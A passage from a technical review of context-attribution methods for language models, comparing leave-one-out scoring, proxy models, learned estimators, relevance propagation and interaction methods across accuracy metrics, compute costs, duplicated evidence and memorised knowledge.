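*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) assumes that a small number of interactions, each among a few sources, largely determine the output. Under this assumption, the number of evaluations its method needs grows with the logarithm of the number of sources. With the paper's settings, 1,000 sources require tens of thousands of evaluations. This is far more than exact LOO would take, but the result predicts the effect of deleting any combination of sources.

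### The test on Llama

The experiments use Llama 3.2 1B and a single prompt with 12 short passages on unrelated subjects. The question is what color a heat-sensitive coating turns, and only passage 7 contains the answer, blue. Each passage has one dial, and the response stays fixed.

Passage 7 had the steepest slope, so the researchers ablated it exactly and kept it in the prompt while estimating the other 11. They ran 128 trials with eight random directions each and computed terms up to the fourth order. The estimated size of the terms fell with each order, which is consistent with stability. But the test covers only four orders and leaves out the passage most likely to violate the condition. Using slope to choose which passage to leave out is also risky in general, because a passage that receives nearly all of a head's attention can have a very small slope.

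Gunn measured orders up to the hundredth and found that their sizes fell faster than exponentially. That experiment varied the training data of microgpt, a tiny model trained on a list of names. Gunn left open how stability changes with the size of the model and the dataset.

Liaw and colleagues plot their estimates for four passages against direct measurements but give no overall error figure. The clearest result is that their estimates varied less between trials than those from Gunn's method with the same number of random directions. For these passages, their uncertainty estimates also stayed above the actual variation and rose with it, as intended. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that testing all 12 passages directly may be faster. Each trial used eight random directions and one exact ablation, so it saved at most three evaluations, and most of the evaluations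 it used took more compute than a forward pass.

### What the bound means for cheaper methods

The lower bound applies only to algorithms that learn about the function by evaluating it and its derivatives. It doesn't conflict with AT2 or the proxies of Liu and colleagues, which need almost no target evaluations for each new prompt, because AT2's trained estimator uses information from other prompts and the proxies use information from another model.

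Liaw and colleagues don't say so, but it follows that their theorem can't guarantee that the resulting scores are accurate. A proxy's scores are accurate only if the proxy and the target respond similarly to deletions, and an estimator's only if the new prompt resembles its training prompts in the ways that matter. The target's stability implies neither condition, and it doesn't guarantee anything about sources that a proxy discards before the target scores the rest.

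One could in principle combine the two approaches by computing all the LOO scores on a proxy and using the sketching algorithm to estimate only the difference between the two models. The guaranteed error would then depend on α for that difference, which could be much smaller than α for the target if the models respond similarly. This would still require evaluating the target, and the number of evaluations saved would depend on how closely the models agree, which has to be measured.

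## What the agreement figures show and how far they reach

The table gives the headline test result for each proxy method and learned estimator, along with the test conditions. The target-call counts exclude the run that generates the target model's response.

| Method | What it approximates | How text goes | Target | Prompt | Headline result | Target calls per new prompt | Training or set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
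| AttriBoT, proxy alone | LOO | Deleted | Llama 3.1 70B | 1,249 tokens on average | Pearson 0.94 (8B proxy), 0.88 (1B) | None | None |
| AttriBoT, proxy then target | LOO | Deleted | Llama 3.1 70B | Same | 85% of outliers in the 8B proxy's top ten | About one per kept source | None |
| Screen-and-apply | LIME, Kernel SHAP | Deleted at random | GPT-4o | Sentences and short questions | Up to 88% lower cost | None if the answers match, otherwise 1,000 | Up to 50 prompts |
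| TracLLM | Texts known to cause the answer | Deleted | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,000 words | Precision 0.94 | Roughly 1,000 | None |
| AttnTrace | Texts known to cause the answer | Random 40% kept | Llama 3.1 8B | 11,000 words | Precision 0.99 | 30 | None |
| AT2 | Random ablation | Masked | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 20,000 characters | Top-5 drop and LDS close to per-example surrogates | Under half a pass | 64,000 passes |
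| vStream | Random ablation of image regions | Hidden | Four models of 7B to 9B | 16 to 128 regions | LDS 0.70 | None | About 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Knot | Changed or wrong answers after removals | Deleted | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | About 11 candidates | Pearson 0.73 | None | Up to 12 removals per training question |
| Sketching | LOO | Masked by degrees | Llama 3.2 1B | 12 short passages | Less variance than Gunn's method | Eight random directions and one ablation | None |

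The figures in the results column measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other. The 88% in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* is a cost saving, while the precision figures for TracLLM and AttnTrace are for planted texts. Even two correlations can't be compared when one is for single deletions and the other is for removing groups of passages.

### The same scores under different metrics

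Suppose four sources have true LOO scores of 3.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0. Method A estimates them as 2.0, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2. Method B estimates them as 0.9, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.0. Only the first source is an outlier by the test described earlier.

| Metric | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top-1 drop | 3.0 | 0.2 |
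| LDS, if effects add up | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Method A identifies the main source but reverses the order of the other three. This barely lowers its Pearson correlation, because the main source accounts for nearly all the variation. Method B ranks a minor source first but otherwise has the order right, so its Spearman correlation is higher than Method A's.

The last row gives the LDS over all 16 combinations of kept and removed sources, assuming that the effects of removing sources add up. Method B scores best here too, even though it identifies the wrong source as the main one. Method A still reaches 0.81, because whether the first source is present determines the result of most comparisons between ablations. A method can therefore have a high LDS even if it ranks the sources in the wrong order or gives the wrong answer to "which passage did this come from?"

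Average precision and the top-1 drop measure how well a method finds the main source. The Spearman correlation over sources is more suitable for judging the full ranking, although much of the order among low scores may be noise. The LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing many sources at once.

None of these metrics suits someone who wants to declare a source irrelevant. Method A gives 0.0 to a source whose true score is 0.2, and its Pearson correlation and average precision do not reveal this error. This user needs an absolute measure of error, namely the highest true score among the sources that the approximate method scores below some cut-off. AttriBoT's recall figure comes closest. If the proxy's top ten hold 85% of the target's outliers, the other 15%, which clearly mattered, rank lower. That is tolerable for a search tool but rather poor for an auditor who wants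 to rule sources out.

### When real methods change places

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* ran several methods on the same three models. These are its results on HotpotQA:

| Target | Method | Top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ContextCite | 41.66 | 86.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | AttriBoT | 23.29 | 31.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | TracLLM | 22.32 | 32.56 | 0.71 |
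| Qwen3 8B | ContextCite | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | AttriBoT | 92.24 | 126.38 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | TracLLM | 88.65 | 125.51 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | ContextCite | 26.51 | 40.06 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 32B | AttriBoT | 27.02 | 38.16 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 32B | TracLLM | 25.79 | 38.50 | 0.73 |

On Qwen3 8B, ContextCite has the best LDS, but AttriBoT's top-1 drop is twice as large. According to the paper, this is because each metric favors methods built like it. The LDS favors a good linear fit to random ablations, which ContextCite computes, while the top-1 drop favors single deletions.

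That can't explain Llama 3 8B, where ContextCite's top-1 drop is almost twice AttriBoT's. No method can beat exact LOO on this measure, so either AttriBoT's shortcuts missed the strongest source in many prompts, or something else differed between the runs, such as the responses under test. Drops add up over all the tokens of a response, so a model that writes longer answers tends to have larger drops. Comparing Qwen's drops with Llama's is therefore not very informative.

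The paper also scores methods by answer accuracy instead of probabilities. It measures how much of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model sees only a method's top k segments, and how much is lost when those segments are removed. The score is the square root of the product of these two shares. For Qwen3 32B and k = 1, the model keeps 86% of the gain when it sees only TracLLM's top segment and loses 25% when that segment is removed, so TracLLM scores √(0.86 × 0.25) = 0.46. ContextCite and AttriBoT both score 0.20. TracLLM comes first in seven of the nine combinations of model and k, although it comes last of these three methods on LDS in every row above.

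This test uses a different dataset as well as a different metric, with cybersecurity questions and six segments per prompt. Some of the scores may also rest on very few questions. On Llama 3 8B, every share for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one-eighth, allowing for rounding, as would happen if the full context had raised the number of correct answers by only eight.

### Relevance propagation against LOO

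Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods in the vStream comparison, scores every token using one forward and one backward pass. At each operation in the backward pass, a rule divides the score among the inputs so that the total stays the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP with LOO. AttnLRP divides the score evenly between the attention weights and the values they multiply. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and gives the whole score to the values.

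Dividing evenly makes the propagated scores depend on how a programmer grouped a multiplication. For example, a network might multiply its three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the others receive 6 each. LOO gives all three inputs a score of 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole product.

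The researchers then tested both versions on BERT-base, a small 12-layer language model, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and full reviews (IMDB). They computed LOO scores by masking one token at a time. For the deletion score, they removed tokens in order of importance, first from the bottom of the ranking and then from the top, and took the difference between the two results. Higher is better:

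| Method | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, deletion score | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with LOO much better than AttnLRP does, yet AttnLRP has the better deletion score. On IMDB, both methods have deletion scores about twice as high as LOO's. Since exact LOO scores so much lower, the deletion score can't show how well a method approximates LOO. It measures the effect of removing more and more tokens together, whereas LOO removes them one at a time.

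You and colleagues also applied the CP-LRP rule to some layers and AttnLRP to the rest. Agreement with LOO improved most when they used CP-LRP in the middle and late layers. They attribute this to AttnLRP's rule for softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into weights. That rule uses a straight-line approximation, which misses large effects when the weights are nearly equal.

In the vStream experiments, relevance propagation looked much better, with an LDS almost as high as that of hiding each region in turn. Those experiments used newer models, larger sources and a different metric, so the two results don't conflict. But a user who wants LOO scores from a large language model can't rely on either result.

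### Deleted text and masked text

AttriBoT deletes sources, while AT2 masks them, which leaves a gap in the token positions. Attention in Llama and Qwen models depends on the distance between tokens, so the two methods differ in how the text after a removed source attends to the text before it.

Deleting a 30-token sentence moves the earlier text 30 tokens closer to the question, which probably matters little. A random ablation that deletes half of a 10,000-token prompt moves the first sentence about 5,000 tokens closer. Masking leaves the text in place, so deletion and masking should agree better for leave-one-out (LOO) than for random ablation. None of the studies in the table appears to have measured how much better.

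The size of the removed pieces also matters. AT2's random masking of single tokens might leave "It … to … in 1931" of the sentence about the Harlow Bridge, while deleting whole sentences leaves the remaining ones intact. Both You and colleagues and Chlenski and colleagues list as a limitation that removal can produce inputs unlike anything the model normally reads, and that its reaction to those inputs may have little to do with the source. Sketching also requires choosing a way to weaken a token by degrees. Liaw and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to do this in context attribution, and that some methods will violate the stability condition in their proof.

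People who can reach a model only through an online interface can't change its attention, so they have to delete parts of the prompt instead. They may then test an estimator trained on masked prompts against deletion scores. It would be sensible to compute both masking and deletion scores on a few dozen prompts first to see how closely they agree. If the two correlate at only 0.9, a correlation of 0.85 between the estimator and deletion is about as good as anyone could expect.

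### Larger and newer targets

The proxy results for AttriBoT come from two models of about 70 billion parameters, both released in 2024. The tests of AT2 and vStream use only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The Qwen3 32B results above extend AttriBoT to a newer but smaller model.

Chlenski and colleagues offer the widest check on newer targets, with 11 models that include Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On BoolQ, the squared correlation between two models' sentence-level LOO scores was 0.826 for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are closely related and the same size. It was 0.561 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. When an open model served as a proxy for a closed one, the median was 0.404 and the highest value was 0.555, so the best open proxy explained a little over half of the variation in the closed model's scores.

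The task matters at least as much as the pair of models. The median over all pairs was 0.152 on WinoGrande, which asks which of two nouns fits a sentence, and 0.451 on BoolQ. The models also agreed less on the answers to WinoGrande (0.224 against 0.718). AttriBoT's high correlations come from HotpotQA, which may be close to the easiest case for a proxy.

In the same study, the open models agreed closely on which segments received attention, with a median squared correlation of 0.904. But one model's average attention barely predicted another's LOO scores, with a median squared correlation of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.042.

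This test is harsh on averaged attention for two reasons. The LOO scores are signed, since a sentence can push the answer toward "true" or "false", but attention weights can't be negative. The segments also included the instructions and the question. A different internal signal, the size of the change in the model's final representation, explained 0.108 of the variation in the size of another model's LOO scores over all segments, but 0.425 over passage sentences alone. Averaged attention might also improve if only passage sentences were scored, and AT2's learned weights might do better still. It is an open question whether they work as well on a model ten times larger than Llama 3.1 8B.

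Newer model designs also change how much compute a proxy saves. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so P in the compute formula should count only active parameters. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion per token, so an 8B proxy would be roughly twice as fast, not 50 times as fast. Knot's target uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, so an ordinary 8B proxy would take more compute than the target.

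### A million tokens

Some recent models accept prompts of a million tokens. Dividing such a prompt into 250-token pieces gives 4,000 sources, so exact LOO takes 4,000 ablations, each on nearly a million tokens. By the formula, running these ablations on a 1B proxy for a 70B target would take 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 times the compute of one target pass over the full prompt. On the typical HotpotQA prompt, the same proxy needed less compute than one target pass over that prompt.

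The real figure is worse, because the 2PT formula leaves out the cost of comparing tokens with one another. Each of n tokens attends to all the earlier ones, which makes about n²/2 pairs. In every layer, each pair takes about four operations per unit of the layer's width. The extra cost is therefore

attention cost ≈ 2 × n² × layers × width

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with a width of 8,192. At HotpotQA's length this adds about 1%. At around 107,000 tokens it equals the 2PT cost, and at a million tokens it is more than nine times as large. Here are the figures for one reading of a million tokens by models with the dimensions of three Llamas, in thousands of trillions of operations. (The real ones can't read that much.)

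| | 70B target | 8B proxy | 1B proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2PT | 140 | 16 | 2 |
| Attention | 1,311 | 262 | 66 |
| Total | 1,451 | 278 | 68 |
| Speed-up by 2PT alone | | 8.75 | 70 |
| Speed-up with attention | | 5.2 | 21 |

The small model has a seventieth of the target's parameters, but its layers × width is a twentieth of the target's, so its advantage shrinks as attention makes up more of the computation. The 4,000 ablations then take as much computation as about 190 readings by the target, instead of 57. Caching also helps less, saving half of the 2PT computation but only a third of the attention computation, because the tokens after the gap must be recomputed and they attend to the most text.

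Searching in rounds scales better. With 4,000 pieces and K = 5, TracLLM would go through ten rounds and score at most 98 groups. But the longest prompts in its tests averaged 18,000 words, or perhaps 25,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues found exact LOO impractical on the longest research papers. The scores needed to check a low-compute method are hardest to get on the prompts where it would help most, which makes any of these results difficult to extend.

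### Tests on long prompts

One way around this is to build prompts in which the right attribution is known in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They then measured the hit ratio, which is the share of a method's total score that falls on the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the question. AT2 was among the seven methods they tested, and their own method was an eighth. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

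| Prompt length in tokens | Equal score for every token | AT2 | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.20% | 20.43% | 45.34% |
| 3,000 | 2.40% | 14.41% | 27.77% |
| 5,000 | 1.44% | 10.03% | 18.92% |
| 10,000 | 0.72% | 5.59% | 15.43% |

At 10,000 tokens, AT2 puts over 94% of its score on text irrelevant to the answer. Much of this is due to the number of irrelevant tokens, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a collapse. The first column implies that about 72 tokens are relevant at every length. The average relevant token gets 3.3 times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times at 10,000. AT2 therefore separates the two kinds of token better in the longer prompt, but the small scores of over 9,900 irrelevant tokens add up to most of the total.

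This may not affect someone who looks only at the highest-scoring tokens. But AT2 adds up token scores, so a long irrelevant passage can get a substantial score from noise alone.

The researchers' own method, attention bias optimization, boosts the attention each token receives. For each prompt, it searches for boosts that make the response more probable, with a penalty on their total size, and uses these boosts as the scores. The penalty favors scores concentrated on a few tokens, as does the hit ratio, so the test suits the method.

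Their second experiment is more neutral because it uses only the ranking. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long multiple-choice prompts and had Qwen3 14B answer from the rest:

| Tokens removed | AT2 | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

The two rankings work about equally well for discarding half the prompt and differ clearly only when almost all of it must be discarded. AT2 was the best of the older methods in this test. Neither experiment compares the scores with LOO on the same prompts, so they show whether a method can find a known answer in a long text, but not how well it predicts the effects of deletions there.

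### Attention that skips or merges tokens

Many systems save compute on long prompts by attending to only some of the tokens. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a design that leaves tokens out of the attention computation but keeps them available to other heads and later layers. This would bring a proxy's speed-up back toward the parameter ratio. It also changes what an estimator such as AT2 can infer from an attention weight.

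Suppose an attention head gives the sentence with the answer a weight of 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 over the rest of a long prompt. If the model then skips most of the prompt and keeps only that sentence and other tokens with a combined weight of 0.10, the sentence's weight rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This is two and a half times the original weight, even though the relative weights of the kept tokens have not changed. Coefficients learned with full attention would be wrong for the new weights, so a user would have to retrain them. A skipped token has a weight of exactly zero in that head, but this is only weak evidence that the token is irrelevant, because another head may have attended to it.

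Other designs merge neighboring tokens into a single compressed entry before computing attention, so one weight covers the whole group. If a group contains both the sentence about the bridge's opening and the one about the ferry, the attention weight can't be used to distinguish them. Hiding just one is also harder, since setting the merged entry's weight to zero hides both. Deleting one is possible, but it may shift the boundaries of every later group and so change more than the deleted sentence.

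Skipping also causes problems for sketching. Scaling a token down may have almost no effect until the token drops out of the selected set, when the output jumps. A Taylor series computed at the full prompt can't predict that jump.

A proxy with ordinary attention avoids all these problems, but it may read things that the target skipped. If the target's heads never selected a relevant sentence, deleting it may barely affect the target's response, while the proxy shows a large effect. The three models on which Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 had ordinary attention, as did Liu and colleagues' proxies and targets. Anyone using either method on a model that skips or merges tokens would need to compare the results with real deletions again, on prompts long enough for the skipping to take effect.

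## Repeated evidence, interactions and prior knowledge

Some errors in a cheap attribution come from the shortcut. Others were already present in the ablation scores that the shortcut imitates. If x is what the user wants to know about a source, then

cheap score − x = (cheap score − target's LOO score) + (target's LOO score − x)

Agreement figures like those in the previous section measure only the first bracket. A proxy that reproduced every LOO score exactly would still mislead a user when LOO assigns a score of zero to the passage that supplied the answer.

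### Two copies of the same passage

Suppose a prompt contains two copies, A and B, of the passage that decides the answer. The log-probability of the response is −0.1 with either copy present and −4.1 with neither:

| Copies kept | Log-probability | Prediction of a linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| A only | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| B only | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Neither | −4.1 | −3.1 |

LOO deletes one copy while the other stays, so each copy scores 0. Under random ablation, each copy has an effect of 4.0 when the other is missing and no effect when it is present. A linear fit therefore gives each copy 2.0. (ContextCite fits log-odds instead, and would give each about 3.2.)

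The linear fit identifies the copies, but its predictions are off by 1.0 in every row, and for the full prompt it predicts a log-probability above zero, which is impossible. The effect it assigns to each copy also shrinks as the number of copies grows. With c copies, each one matters only when the other c − 1 are gone, so its average effect is 4.0 / 2^(c − 1), which is 0.25 for five copies.

Hierarchical scoring makes the problem worse. If A and B are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph changes nothing, so both paragraphs score zero and the method discards both copies. If they share a paragraph, deleting it lowers the log-probability by 4.0, so the method keeps it, but in the next stage each copy scores zero again and the sentence scores add up to zero. We therefore can't assume that the 0.97 correlation between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores on HotpotQA holds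 for prompts with repeated evidence. Proxy pruning can fail too, because the proxy's LOO scores for the two copies will also be near zero.

The usual accuracy test can penalize a method for finding the copies. Suppose LOO identifies only one outlier source, a sentence other than A and B with a score of 0.3. A method that ranks A and B first and this sentence third gets an average precision of 1/3, while a method that ranks the sentence first and the two copies last gets 1.

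Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing LOO scores, because retrieval systems often return the same information more than once. This works best before the model answers, because deleting a copy afterwards produces scores for a different prompt from the one the model answered. The user can instead leave both copies in and ablate them together as one source, which here gives a score of 4.0. Both methods require finding the duplicates. Identical text is easy to find, but repeated information is harder to detect in two news reports of the same event, which may share one fact and differ in everything else.

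### Evidence that works only in combination

The earlier example about the birthplace of a bridge's engineer is the reverse case. The log-probability was −0.1 with both sentences present and −4.1 otherwise. The difference between the two cases shows up in the interaction, a number that belongs to the pair:

interaction = u(A and B) − u(A only) − u(B only) + u(neither)

where u is the log-probability of the response with those sources present.

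| | LOO score of each | Average effect of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one fact | 0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |
| Two facts needed together | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The linear fit gives identical scores in two opposite cases. LOO distinguishes them, but its scores add up to 0 in one case and 8.0 in the other, although deleting both sources causes a drop of 4.0 in each. Any method that adds up one score per source, including AT2, has this limit. Adding the interaction as a third term describes both cases exactly.

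The difficulty is knowing which combinations to look at. A prompt with 41 sentences has 820 pairs and 10,660 triples. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, search for the important ones with decision trees. The "proxy" in the name is this set of trees, which they fit separately for each prompt. It is not a smaller language model, and the model under study still runs every ablation:

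1. Hide random subsets of the sources and record the model's output each time.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees predict the output from the list of sources that remain.
3. Rewrite the trees as a sum of terms, each belonging to one source or one combination, and keep the largest. About 200 terms were enough on two of the test tasks.
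4. If it improves the predictions, refit the sizes of those terms to the recorded outputs.

A small decision tree can describe the duplicate example. It splits first on whether A is present. If A is present, it predicts −0.1. If not, it splits on B and predicts −0.1 when B is present and −4.1 when B is absent.

Because trees choose one split at a time, they work best when the sources in an important combination also matter alone or in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues tested for this structure in film reviews and captioned images. When they dropped one source from one of the strongest combinations, the smaller combination was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time on average. In a simulation without this structure, the trees did badly.

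The researchers compared ProxySPEX mainly with LASSO, the kind of regression that ContextCite uses, by measuring how much of the variation in the model's output each explanation could predict on 1,000 new ablations. ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better on average over four datasets, including the question-answering sets HotpotQA and DROP. LASSO leveled off as the number of ablations grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. When each method chose sources to delete together, ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more. The duplicate example suggests why. A linear fit may select only copy A for deletion, which leaves the output unchanged, while a model with an interaction term can capture the effect of deleting both copies.

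ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX, the earlier method based on sparse interactions, with about a tenth of the model runs. That figure comes from tests on film reviews and captions with the small models DistilBERT and CLIP. Total running time fell less, by factors of about three and five.

The method still needs many more model runs than LOO. For n sources, the main experiments used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) ablations. A HotpotQA prompt of 64 sentences therefore took 768 to 3,072 runs, compared with 65 for exact LOO. A 1B language model could do the 3,072 runs with about as much compute as 44 runs of a 70B target, but the experiments don't test whether small and large language models share the same interactions. The size of the HotpotQA model is also unclear, because the main text names an 8B Llama model and the appendix names a 3B one.

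The trees may also be wrong about the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, add a correction:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

Thies and colleagues compute the term for the trees exactly and estimate the term for the errors from existing ablations. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. But the estimated correction is noisy, and the noise grows with the number of sources and the size of the combination. The correction reliably improved scores for single sources. For combinations, they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 sources, and in medium-sized problems it needed more than 10,000 ablations before it helped. Someone looking for pairs among the 41 sentences of a typical HotpotQA prompt would probably do better with the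 uncorrected trees.

### What the model already knows

A fact the model learned in training acts like another copy of the passage that states it, and deleting parts of the context cannot remove that copy. Random ablation therefore always leaves at least one copy, so the passage's average effect falls close to zero, as does its leave-one-out (LOO) score.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, a July 2026 study from Aalto University, tested this by teaching models part of the evidence:

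1. The researchers took multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and two collections of related documents.
2. For each question they chose three passages from each collection, and GPT-4o joined the six into one continuous text. The resulting dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions.
3. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on one of the two collections.
4. They ran four attribution methods on the original and fine-tuned models and compared the rankings.

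Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

The study's consistency score compares the rankings before and after fine-tuning. It gives most weight to the top positions, and identical rankings score 1. The preservation score is the harmonic mean of consistency and the accuracy-based score from the previous section, measured on the original model, so a method needs to do well on both to score high.

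| Method | Consistency, Llama 3 8B | Consistency, Qwen3 8B | Consistency, Qwen3 32B | Preservation, average of nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

These consistency scores indicate less agreement than they appear to, because two unrelated rankings of six segments would score about 0.31 to 0.33 on average under the study's settings, depending on how the formula treats the end of the list. AttriBoT and TracLLM barely exceed that on the two 8B models.

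Unlike the other three methods, TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context, without using the response's probability. Its scores changed only slightly after fine-tuning, while those of the other methods shifted downward, as expected if the models needed the text less. But a stable method isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always ranked segments by prompt position would be perfectly consistent. TokenShapley's LDS on HotpotQA was only 0.11 or 0.12. TracLLM had the best average preservation score despite its unstable rankings, because its top segments were the most useful for answering.

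Whether a changed ranking is an error depends on whether the user wants to measure support or influence. Under the study's test, a segment that supports the answer should keep its score after the model learns the same fact. That is reasonable if the score measures support, but a score that measures influence should fall, so AttriBoT could approximate LOO perfectly and still fail the test.

The researchers also converted each method's scores into labels to test whether they could distinguish segments of the fine-tuning documents from segments the model had never seen. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%. But this test includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context. The model may need none of the six segments for those questions, so deleting a segment may have little effect whether or not the model has seen it before. The study also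 has no comparison model fine-tuned on unrelated documents, so it can't show how much of the change in rankings comes from fine-tuning in general.

### When the proxy and the target know different things

The Aalto study compares models of equal size, but its result suggests that the knowledge gap mentioned earlier, where the target learned a fact and the proxy did not, could distort a proxy's rankings. Larger models tend to remember more facts, so the small proxy would usually be the one that leans too heavily on the passage. This is an inference from the study, not something it measured. With invented probabilities for the response, the scores might be:

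| | With the passage | Without it | LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, which knows the fact | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Proxy, which does not | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |

In this case, the error comes from using the proxy in place of the target. The proxy correctly identifies a passage that supports the answer but greatly overestimates how much the target relied on it.

The closest evidence comes from *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). They had models answer questions from retrieved passages, then replaced a value in the answer, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages. If the model still gave the original value, they concluded it was answering from memory. The share of such answers rose from 1.2% for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 8.2% for the 7B version and 13.3% for the 14B. It was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, so a proxy from another family may differ from its target even at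 a similar size.

The rates depend on the false value. For the 14B model, the rate was 8.5% when the new date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off. The rates probably understate how often a large model could answer without the passage, because a model can repeat the altered value even when it has memorized the true one. In about a quarter of its records, the 14B model reported the false value, but also gave the one it had memorized and disputed the source. The smaller Qwen models did this only once in total. If the passage were deleted in such a case, the 14B model could answer from memory, and the LOO score would be low.

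Abbas and colleagues also tested whether LOO scores can distinguish answers from memory from answers based on the retrieved passages. Given one of each, LOO ranked them correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Repetition may partly explain this result, because if several passages state the same date, deleting one has little effect even when the model took the date from the context. Comparing the probability of the disputed token with and without the whole context worked better, at 79% on average.

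An experiment on two older models, OPT and GPT-Neo, separates the effect of training data from that of model size. *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models* (Flemings, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the log-probability of a response changed when its context was removed. Both models have 1.3 billion parameters and similar designs, but GPT-Neo's training data included abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, and OPT's did not. On questions about PubMed abstracts, the change was 45.66 for OPT and 38.79 for GPT-Neo, which is 15% lower.

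Training on the abstracts may not explain the whole gap. In one of the paper's tables, GPT-Neo is also 9% below OPT for news articles, though another table has the same figure for both models. Flemings and colleagues then compared OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found that the larger ones generally depended less on the context, with some exceptions. Each model scored its own responses, whereas a proxy model scores responses written by the target model.

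Other studies suggest that size has more than one effect:

- *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) reports that larger models hold on to what they know more stubbornly when the context contradicts it.
- *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared Llama 2 7B and 70B. When a wrong answer that the model remembered also appeared in the context, the two were about equally likely to stick with it.
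- Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that their largest models resisted false statements in the context four times as well as the smallest, but were twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens from it.
- In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, larger models were less inclined to repeat a sentence from the context, but the context disturbed the probability of other responses more.

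A large target model's output may therefore depend more than its proxy's on some sources, including irrelevant ones, and less on passages that state facts the target learned in training.

AttriBoT's results suggest some limit on how common the problem is. HotpotQA's questions are about Wikipedia, which a 70B model surely remembers far better than a 1B model does, yet the correlation between their LOO scores was 0.88. This difference in memory should matter even less for documents that neither model saw in training. *OKBench* (2025) found that larger models had only a slight edge when they answered questions generated from recent news without context, and that this edge was smaller than on benchmarks of memorized facts.

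A user with access to log-probabilities can check for a knowledge gap by computing each model's probability of the response without any context. If the passage in the table is the only relevant one, these probabilities would be about 0.90 for the target and 0.05 for the proxy. That difference would be a good reason to run the target once more without the proxy's top-ranked passage.
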